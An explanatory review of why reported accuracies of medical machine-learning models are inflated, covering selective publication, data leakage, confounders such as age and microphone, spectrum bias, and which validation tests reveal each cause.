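Selective publication can inflate reported accuracy even when every team makes no mistakes and tests one model once, on people whose data it has never used before. Suppose many teams each have a model with a true accuracy of 75% and test it on 20 people, and journals only publish accuracies of 85% or more. By luck alone, about 23% of the teams will get at least 17 of the 20 right. Their average accuracy will be about 88%, so the published studies will overstate the true accuracy by about 13 points.

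With 100 test cases, only about 1% of teams would reach 85%, and they would average about 86%. The bias among the published studies is nearly as large, but there are hardly any of them. In practice, a team that has tested 100 people will probably find a journal for 75%. If 100 small teams face the cut-off and ten larger ones publish whatever they find, a reviewer will see 23 small studies averaging 88% and ten larger ones averaging 75%. The plain average is 84%. Weighting by the number of people tested lowers it to 79%, which is still 4 points too high. (Saidi and colleagues' publication threshold is a more general version of this.)

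If one of the 23 teams then tests its model on a large new group, it should expect an accuracy of about 75%. The 13-point drop occurs because the first result was lucky, though readers may blame the new hospital or its patients.

In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) report direct evidence that researchers select results. They extracted 306,888 AUC values and their confidence limits from abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Textbooks and papers often call an AUC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. Without selection, a histogram of AUCs should be smooth, but this one had too many values just above each cut-off and too few just below. These irregularities involved thousands of AUCs.

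The figures cover all kinds of clinical prediction, from blood tests to neural networks, and come only from abstracts. White and colleagues checked their extraction program against hundreds of abstracts read by hand, and its errors seem too few to have caused the pattern.

The histogram is good evidence that selection happens but weak evidence of its size, because it can't show how far a result has moved. An AUC that rose from 0.79 to 0.81 after a team dropped a few awkward patients looks the same as one that rose from 0.70 to 0.81. The first change would be dishonest but far too small to explain gaps of 10 or 15 points.

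White and colleagues blame researchers more than journals, because the pattern also appeared in PLOS ONE, a journal that welcomes negative results. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't separate two decisions researchers make, reanalysing data until the AUC passes 0.8 and not publishing an AUC of 0.78. White and colleagues list ways to raise an AUC, including trying different cut-points, removing patients who are hard to fit, choosing the best random seed and rounding up. They note that some researchers do these things believing they are standard practice.

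### Registering a study before the results are known

Registration, in which a team publicly records its planned analysis in advance, lets outsiders see which studies were never published and whether the reported model is the one planned. Researchers have been asking for it for years. *Improving the Transparency of Prognosis Research* (2014) cites a review in which more than 98% of 1,915 articles on prognostic factors in cancer reported at least one positive finding. Critics replied that registration would mostly uncover more small, flawed studies, but a reviewer would want to know about those too, because the small, flawed studies with good results are already published.

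Little had changed by 2020, when the *UMBRELLA protocol*, a plan for reviewing heart-failure models, noted that studies of this kind typically had neither a registration nor a published protocol. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, October 2026) still described registration as nearly absent from research on appendicitis in children. It also says that selective reporting "almost certainly" operates in that field, but it infers this from other fields and from the very high accuracies reported, such as an AUC of about 0.996 for one model, and doesn't measure it.

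Registration would work less well here than in drug trials, where the data don't exist until the trial starts. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) found that 75 of 119 studies used existing data. A team can analyse such data first and then register the analysis it prefers. White and colleagues add that published protocols have not stopped researchers from changing their analyses. It would be safer for someone else to hold the test labels until the team submits its final model, as Kaggle does for its final ranking.

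### Why funnel plots and trim-and-fill can miss the bias

Reviewers usually look for missing studies with a funnel plot, often accompanied by two calculations. Egger's test checks whether the less precise studies report systematically different results. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel, adds imaginary ones to balance it, and recalculates the average.

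In *Applications of machine learning algorithms to detect digital addiction*, Xu, Zheng and Long (2026) applied Egger's test and trim-and-fill to 75 datasets about compulsive use of the internet, games and phones. Egger's test was not significant, and trim-and-fill changed the pooled accuracy from 87% to 90%. Xu and colleagues call the change negligible and see no compelling evidence of publication bias.

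Trim-and-fill raised the accuracy, which should have worried the meta-analysts, because a correction for publication bias is supposed to lower it. To raise it, the method must have added imaginary studies with above-average accuracies, as though researchers had left their best results unpublished.

A likely reason is that the datasets differed. Xu and colleagues report that 99.5% of the variation in accuracy was not due to chance. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if the average is 87%, real differences can put results much further below the average than above it. Trim-and-fill treats this asymmetry as a sign of missing studies on the other side, whatever its cause.

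The task may also have varied with study size. In 56 of the datasets, researchers used a self-report questionnaire to classify people as addicted, and accuracy averaged 89%, compared with 81% where the standard was behavioural data. Predicting one questionnaire from another is fairly easy. If the biggest datasets, one of which had 45,153 people, were mostly surveys, their high accuracies would hide any inflation among the small ones.

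Funnel plots also can't reveal a bias that all the studies share, because it moves the whole funnel without changing its shape. Xu and colleagues pooled only the best model from each dataset, and nearly all the studies had tested their models internally, so a shared bias is likely in their meta-analysis. Funnel plots can't reveal bias when all the studies are small either, as in Kambeitz and colleagues' review of depression.

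A review can also infer publication bias from evidence that doesn't support it. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026) reviews models that predict whether a severe facial pain will return after surgery. It reports a pooled AUC of 0.86 on training data and cites an Egger's test with p < 0.001 as confirmation of publication bias. But the test statistic is negative (−9.59), which in the usual form of the test means that the less precise studies had lower AUCs, whereas publication bias should give them higher ones.

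Arithmetic can produce this result without any bias, because a high accuracy or AUC automatically has a smaller standard error. With 100 people, the standard error of an accuracy is 4.3 points at 75% but 2.2 points at 95%. Studies with high results therefore look more precise than they would on size alone. (Xu and colleagues applied a transformation to their accuracies that largely removes this link.)

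Reviewers sometimes misread Egger's test. *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions* (2023) reports no small-study effects and cites an Egger's p-value below 0.001, but a value that low is strong evidence of them. A plot of accuracy against the number of people tested is easier to read and avoids the built-in link between an accuracy and its standard error.

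## Experiments on leakage and confounding

Tuning on the test set and selective publication inflate accuracy less as studies grow, but other faults, including several forms of leakage, can inflate it almost as much with 10,000 patients as with 100. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers 22 papers that found errors in published research across 17 fields. All 22 report leakage, which affected 294 studies in total.

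By May 2024 the updated list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields, most of them medical fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that medical researchers put more effort into dealing with errors because the errors can do more harm. The list can't show how common leakage is, because the studies aren't a random sample and nearly a quarter of them come from a single review of legal research. Among the medical reviews, the share of affected studies ranged from 18 of 122 to 21 of 24.

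Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage in three groups:

- The team doesn't keep the training and test data apart. It may have no test set, fill in missing values or choose features using everybody, or have copies of the same case in both sets. One review on the list found that 27 of 71 medical studies had never split their data.
- The model uses a feature that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for high blood pressure.
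- The test set doesn't represent the people whom the claim is about. It may contain older data than the training set, the same patients as the training set, or an unusual selection of patients. A study of tissue images had different images of the same patients in both sets, and a study of autism left out the borderline cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan count an unusual selection of patients as leakage because, like other forms of leakage, it makes a model look better than it is. They acknowledge that earlier writers did not classify it this way.

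### Splitting by recording or by person

Phones and wearable sensors produce many recordings of each person. If a team splits the recordings at random, most people will have some in the training set and some in the test set. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with four people and one feature, walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. A model trained on nine of each person's ten recordings can match the tenth to that person by speed and give the same diagnosis, so it will be 100% accurate on those recordings but right only about half the time on new people.

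To measure the effect on real data, Saeb and colleagues used phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. When they split the data by recording, the model was wrong about 2% of the time, whether they used two people or all 30. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% when they trained each model on 29 people and tested it on the remaining one. The gap could easily be larger in diagnosis. Everyone in this dataset did all six activities, so recognising the person didn't reveal the activity, whereas a patient has the same diagnosis in every recording.

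In simulations, the gap shrank as the number of patients rose from 4 to 32, because patients became harder to tell apart, but it did not disappear.

Of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 made the mistake of splitting their data by recording. Their median accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 87.0% for the studies that split by person. The studies differed in their tasks and patients, so the 7.4-point difference is only a rough guide to how much splitting by recording inflates accuracy.

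*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) debates whether to split data by person. Little argues that people can differ so much that a model trained without a particular person lacks the patterns it needs to classify them. Splitting by person would then give too low an accuracy, so Little considers it better to remove whatever lets the model recognise individuals. Saeb and colleagues reply that new patients are, by definition, people the model has not seen, and that with a random split of recordings a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

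For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues have the better argument. A clinic needs to know if a model does badly on people it wasn't trained on, even if more training data would help. Varoquaux adds that the right way to split the data depends on the intended use. If doctors will use a tool to follow known patients over time, developers should test it on those patients' later recordings.

Little also points out that if all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can use age to tell the two groups apart. Splitting the data by person won't prevent or reveal this, and it may even make readers trust the result more.

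### Brain scans split by slice

Software can cut a three-dimensional brain scan into many flat slices, and slices from the same brain look alike. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three neural networks to separate patients from healthy people. They split the data once by person and once by slice. The table shows the range of accuracies across the three networks.

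| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, OASIS collection | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI collection | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's disease, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI collection | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease, one clinical dataset | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
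| OASIS scans with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

In the last row, Yagis and colleagues labelled people as ill or healthy at random, so the labels contained no information about disease. The 94–96% accuracy came entirely from the model recognising individual people.

For Alzheimer's disease, the correct split gave higher accuracy with 200 people than with 34, as expected from a learning curve, but splitting by slice removed the larger sample's advantage. This kind of leakage can therefore contribute to the fall in reported accuracy as studies get larger, but a large sample doesn't prevent it. Yagis and colleagues list nine published studies with clear leakage, which reported accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. The highest came from a study of 1,726 people.

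One of the nine studies reported 96% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS for whom Yagis and colleagues' similar networks reached only 66%. Not all of that difference is overoptimism about what scans can show, because Yagis and colleagues' networks had largely memorised their training data, and a better model might have done well without leakage. Lu and colleagues, for example, reached 91% for Alzheimer's disease with a careful split. An accuracy inflated by leakage can be close to what a good model would achieve, but it does not measure how well the model that produced it works.

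Leakage doesn't always reproduce an implausible result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to repeat a study that had reported accuracies of up to 99.99% from functional scans. Splitting the data by slice instead of by person raised accuracy considerably, but the median was only 84%.

Leakage sometimes has a small effect on accuracy. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) examined a popular collection of brain tumour scans and found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points, probably because tumours are visible on a scan, so a model can get the answer right without recognising the patient.

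### Leaks that barely matter and one that lowers the result

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, compared several kinds of data leakage in the same analysis. They took four collections of brain scans, mostly from children and adolescents, and calculated how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They then used these connections to predict age, reasoning test scores and attention problems. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in one collection of about 400 to 600 people.

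| Fault | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Features chosen using everybody | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 20% of people duplicated | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Site differences corrected using everybody | 0.79–0.80 | 0.29–0.30 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Adjustment for covariates using everybody | 0.78 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

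Leakage mattered most where the scans contained the least information. Choosing features before splitting the data made useless predictions of attention problems look moderately good, with a correlation of 0.48. That would correspond to an accuracy of about 66% if half of the children counted as having attention problems and the predicted and actual scores both followed bell curves. The same leakage hardly changed the results for age, which the scans predict well. Psychiatric diagnoses are probably more like attention problems than like age in this respect.

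When Rosenblatt and colleagues adjusted for covariates (other characteristics of the participants) on the whole dataset, the correlations fell. Adjusting this way is still a mistake, but it makes a model look worse than it is.

Relatives made little difference because most participants had no relative in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only pairs of twins from another dataset, putting one twin in the training data and the other in the test data raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. Leakage about the scanning site would probably also matter far more if a team scanned all its patients at one hospital and all its healthy volunteers at another. The study did not include neural networks, which can memorise more of their training data.

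Selecting features before separating the training and test data distorted results least in the largest dataset, of nearly 8,000 children. In samples of 100, the effect of some leaks was unpredictable. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test data could change the correlation between predicted and actual reasoning scores by anything from −0.34 to +0.25 in a single round of cross-validation, so a team can't assume that a leak that is usually harmless had no effect on its own study.

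### A label that the model can calculate

The clearest example of leakage that a larger sample cannot fix comes from an audit of software for detecting autism. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) started with a pipeline that combined brain scans with two sets of screening questionnaires and had a reported balanced accuracy of 99.9%.

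In both datasets, the label depended only on the sum of ten questionnaire answers. Toddlers were labelled positive if they scored at least 4 and adults if they scored at least 7, without exception in 1,758 records. The model was given the ten answers, so it only had to learn to add them and apply the cutoff. Without the questionnaires, balanced accuracy fell to 63.7%. It fell to 55.7% when Ubaida and colleagues stopped choosing models by their test results and replaced some outputs that the code had generated from the correct labels.

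Their best properly tested system, which combined scans with demographic information, reached 63.2%. This isn't directly comparable with the 55.7%, because both the system and the testing changed.

This pipeline was unusually flawed, so its 37-point drop can't be used to estimate the drop in a typical study. But Ubaida and colleagues note that studies using these questionnaires report accuracies of 95% to 100%. A milder version of the same problem affects models that predict an autism diagnosis from records of the assessment used to make that diagnosis.

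### Detecting depression and Parkinson's disease from voice

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that tried to detect depression from audio. They concluded that 12 had leakage or were at high risk of it, mostly because the same speakers were in both the training and test data. The evidence is fairly specific for eight of the 12. For two others, the only evidence is that the model's results on the training and validation data looked suspiciously similar.

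The 12 suspect studies reported an average accuracy of 82%, and the other 13 averaged 80%. Overlapping speakers therefore can't explain most of the high accuracies, unless many of the 13 had the same fault that their papers and code didn't reveal. The studies also aren't independent, since 20 of the 25 used the same collection of 189 interviews.

Sha and colleagues then tested the effect of speaker overlap with a simple classifier that gives each recording the label of the most similar recordings in the training data. Allowing the same speakers in both the training and test data raised sensitivity from 42% to 60% and left specificity at 68%. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, because most of the test cases evidently weren't depressed, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The random seed affected accuracy more than speaker overlap did, with results ranging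 from 50% to 76% over 50 runs.

They also trained several models on Bridge2AI, a collection of recordings from 833 people, many of them patients at specialist clinics. For depression, the average of sensitivity and specificity was between 50% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is only weak evidence that voices carry no sign of depression, because most of the models used just 11 summary measures of speech and many participants had other illnesses that affect the voice. Mazur and colleagues' voice tool did much better.

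*Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?* (Ge, Lueck and colleagues, 2023) examines three published models for detecting Parkinson's disease from recordings of people saying "aaah", with reported accuracies of 94% to 99%. Ge and colleagues first kept each person's recordings together when splitting the data, then equalised the numbers of recordings from patients and healthy people, and finally matched the groups on age and sex. They did this for a widely used dataset of 31 people and for a much larger one that volunteers had recorded on their phones.

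| Recordings | Accuracy with all faults | Accuracy with none | AUC with all faults | AUC with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 92–96% | 62–68% | 0.95–0.98 | 0.68–0.70 |
| About 59,000 | 72–75% | 53–55% | 0.78–0.81 | 0.55–0.57 |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from equalising the groups. In the small dataset, 75% of the recordings came from patients, so labelling everyone as ill would have been 75% accurate before that step and 50% accurate afterwards. But AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of patients, also fell by 0.28 in the small dataset and 0.23 in the large one, so most of the drop is real. When Ge and colleagues discarded the same number of recordings at random and left the faults in place, accuracy fell by only about 5 points in the small dataset and 1 in the large one.

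Each correction lowered accuracy, but matching on age and sex lowered it much more in the large dataset, which had 300 times as many recordings, than in the small one. The age imbalance was worse in the large dataset, where the average age was 64 for recordings from patients and 41 for those from healthy people, compared with 68 and 60 in the small one.

### When age or the microphone gives away the diagnosis

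Age is a confounder in these recordings because it differs between the ill and healthy groups and a model can detect it in the data. A model uses whatever differences separate the groups, whether or not the disease causes them. These may be differences in age, sex, microphone, scanner or recruitment site.

Suppose the invented speech team recorded 90% of its patients on a clinic's microphone and 90% of its healthy volunteers on a university's. A model that detects only the microphone will be 90% accurate, whether the team records 100 people or 100,000. Testing the model on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same link between microphone and diagnosis. In a clinic that records everyone on one microphone, the model couldn't distinguish patients from healthy people.

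Differences between scanners and sites cause the same problem in images, as they did in Belov and colleagues' depression data. In the brain tumour collection, nearly all the images without a tumour came from one source, and the training images of glioma, a type of tumour, came from another. Models often misclassified gliomas from a third source as another type of tumour or as no tumour, although those gliomas may also have looked different for medical reasons.

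*Revealing Confounding Biases* (Goria, Polle and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple benchmark for estimating how far confounders such as age, sex and accent exaggerate a speech model's overall results. A related check is to train a model on the confounders alone. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Purkayastha, 2026) did this with Bridge2AI data, in which people with Parkinson's disease were on average 27.5 years older than the healthy group. Age alone had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a large neural network that analysed participants' speech.

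Among people aged 60 to 80, where the two groups were almost the same age, the speech model had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for age alone, so the model had learned something besides age. But all 62 Canadian participants in this comparison had Parkinson's disease, so any feature typical of the Canadian recordings also predicted the diagnosis. Among only the 84 Americans in this age range, the AUC was 0.73, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.84, so the drop from 0.79 may be due to chance.

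The corresponding check was impossible for dementia. The speech model's AUC was 0.81 among people aged 60 to 80, but only two of the Americans in that age range had dementia, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.81 reflects the disease rather than the country.

These checks are rare. Purkayastha looked at 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson's disease and found that only seven gave the ages of both groups. None compared its model with one that used only age.

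A screening tool for Parkinson's disease may reasonably use age, because the disease is more common in older people. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, so a voice model has to predict better than age alone, just as COVID-19 audio models had to improve on asking about symptoms. Age also looks far more informative in a study that compares people in their seventies with people in their forties than it would be in a clinic where nearly everyone is over 60.

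Comparison with a simple baseline is useful for other kinds of data too. Ellis and Patel, in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, predicted 607 diseases in UK Biobank. For most of them, adding blood proteins to age, sex and education improved the average AUC by 10% or less. In Ubaida and colleagues' autism data, a model that used only characteristics such as age, sex, IQ and movement in the scanner, with no measure of brain activity, had an AUC of 0.62. The best model based on scans alone had an AUC of 0.68.

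Matching patients and healthy people removes a confounder only if somebody recorded it. Matching also discards data. Purkayastha could form only 28 pairs matched on age and sex from the older Americans. Recruiting comparable groups and recording them in the same way from the start usually loses less data.

### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

A study can avoid leakage, match its groups on age and sex, use a large test set, and still report a higher accuracy than the model would reach in a clinic. Clinical researchers call this spectrum bias, and it happens when the patients are clearly ill and the comparison group is unusually healthy.

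A model tested on clear cases and healthy volunteers can be less accurate in a memory clinic because both groups there are harder to classify. Suppose the model gives everyone a score, and clear cases score on average two standard deviations above healthy volunteers. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off is halfway between them, the model is right 84% of the time. In the clinic, patients with the disease have milder cases, which lowers their scores by, say, half a standard deviation. Those without it have other problems, perhaps depression or poor sleep, which raise their scores by the same amount. The best possible accuracy with equal groups is now 69%. Testing another 10,000 clear cases and healthy volunteers would not reveal this drop, because 84% is the correct accuracy for that easier task.

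Excluding doubtful cases, as in the autism study, has a similar effect. Suppose an illness is a matter of degree, doctors diagnose the more severe half of the people they see, and a model's score correlates at 0.7 with severity. The model will classify about 75% of people correctly. If the team excludes the third of people closest to the dividing line, the model's accuracy rises to about 83%. Teams often have a good reason to exclude these people, because experts disagree about their diagnosis, but doctors would most want help with these cases.

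Ge and colleagues raise a related problem in Parkinson's research, which is that recognising people who already have a diagnosis is of little use. Patients in the small voice dataset had been diagnosed almost seven years earlier on average. None of the experiments above varied only the severity of the patients' disease, so it is uncertain how much testing on established cases inflates accuracy. One indication is that Lu and colleagues' Alzheimer's model was much less accurate at predicting which people with mild impairment would develop the disease than at recognising established disease. Severity may not explain the whole difference, because predicting the future is also harder in other ways.

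Comparing clear cases with healthy people is still a reasonable first experiment, since a model that can't separate them isn't worth testing further. But it is a mistake to present the result as the accuracy to expect in a clinic.

### Which tests reveal which causes

The table lists these causes with those from the experiments on tuning and publication. A new test set from the same source consists of new people whom the team recruits and records exactly as before.

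| Cause of the inflated accuracy | Does it shrink as studies grow? | Does a new test set from the same source reveal it? | Does external validation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only the lucky results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning on the test set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing features before the split | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same person in training and test data | Sometimes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |
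| Copies of the same case in both sets | Not if the share of copies stays the same | Yes | Yes, if the new data contain no copies |
| A feature that gives away the answer | No | No | Only if the feature is missing or means something else there |
| Patients and healthy people differ in age or sex | No | No | Only if the new groups are better matched |
| Different microphones, scanners or sites for the two groups | No | No | Usually, unless the new data have the same pattern |
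| Clear cases compared with very healthy people | No | No | Only if the new study includes the people doctors would really test |
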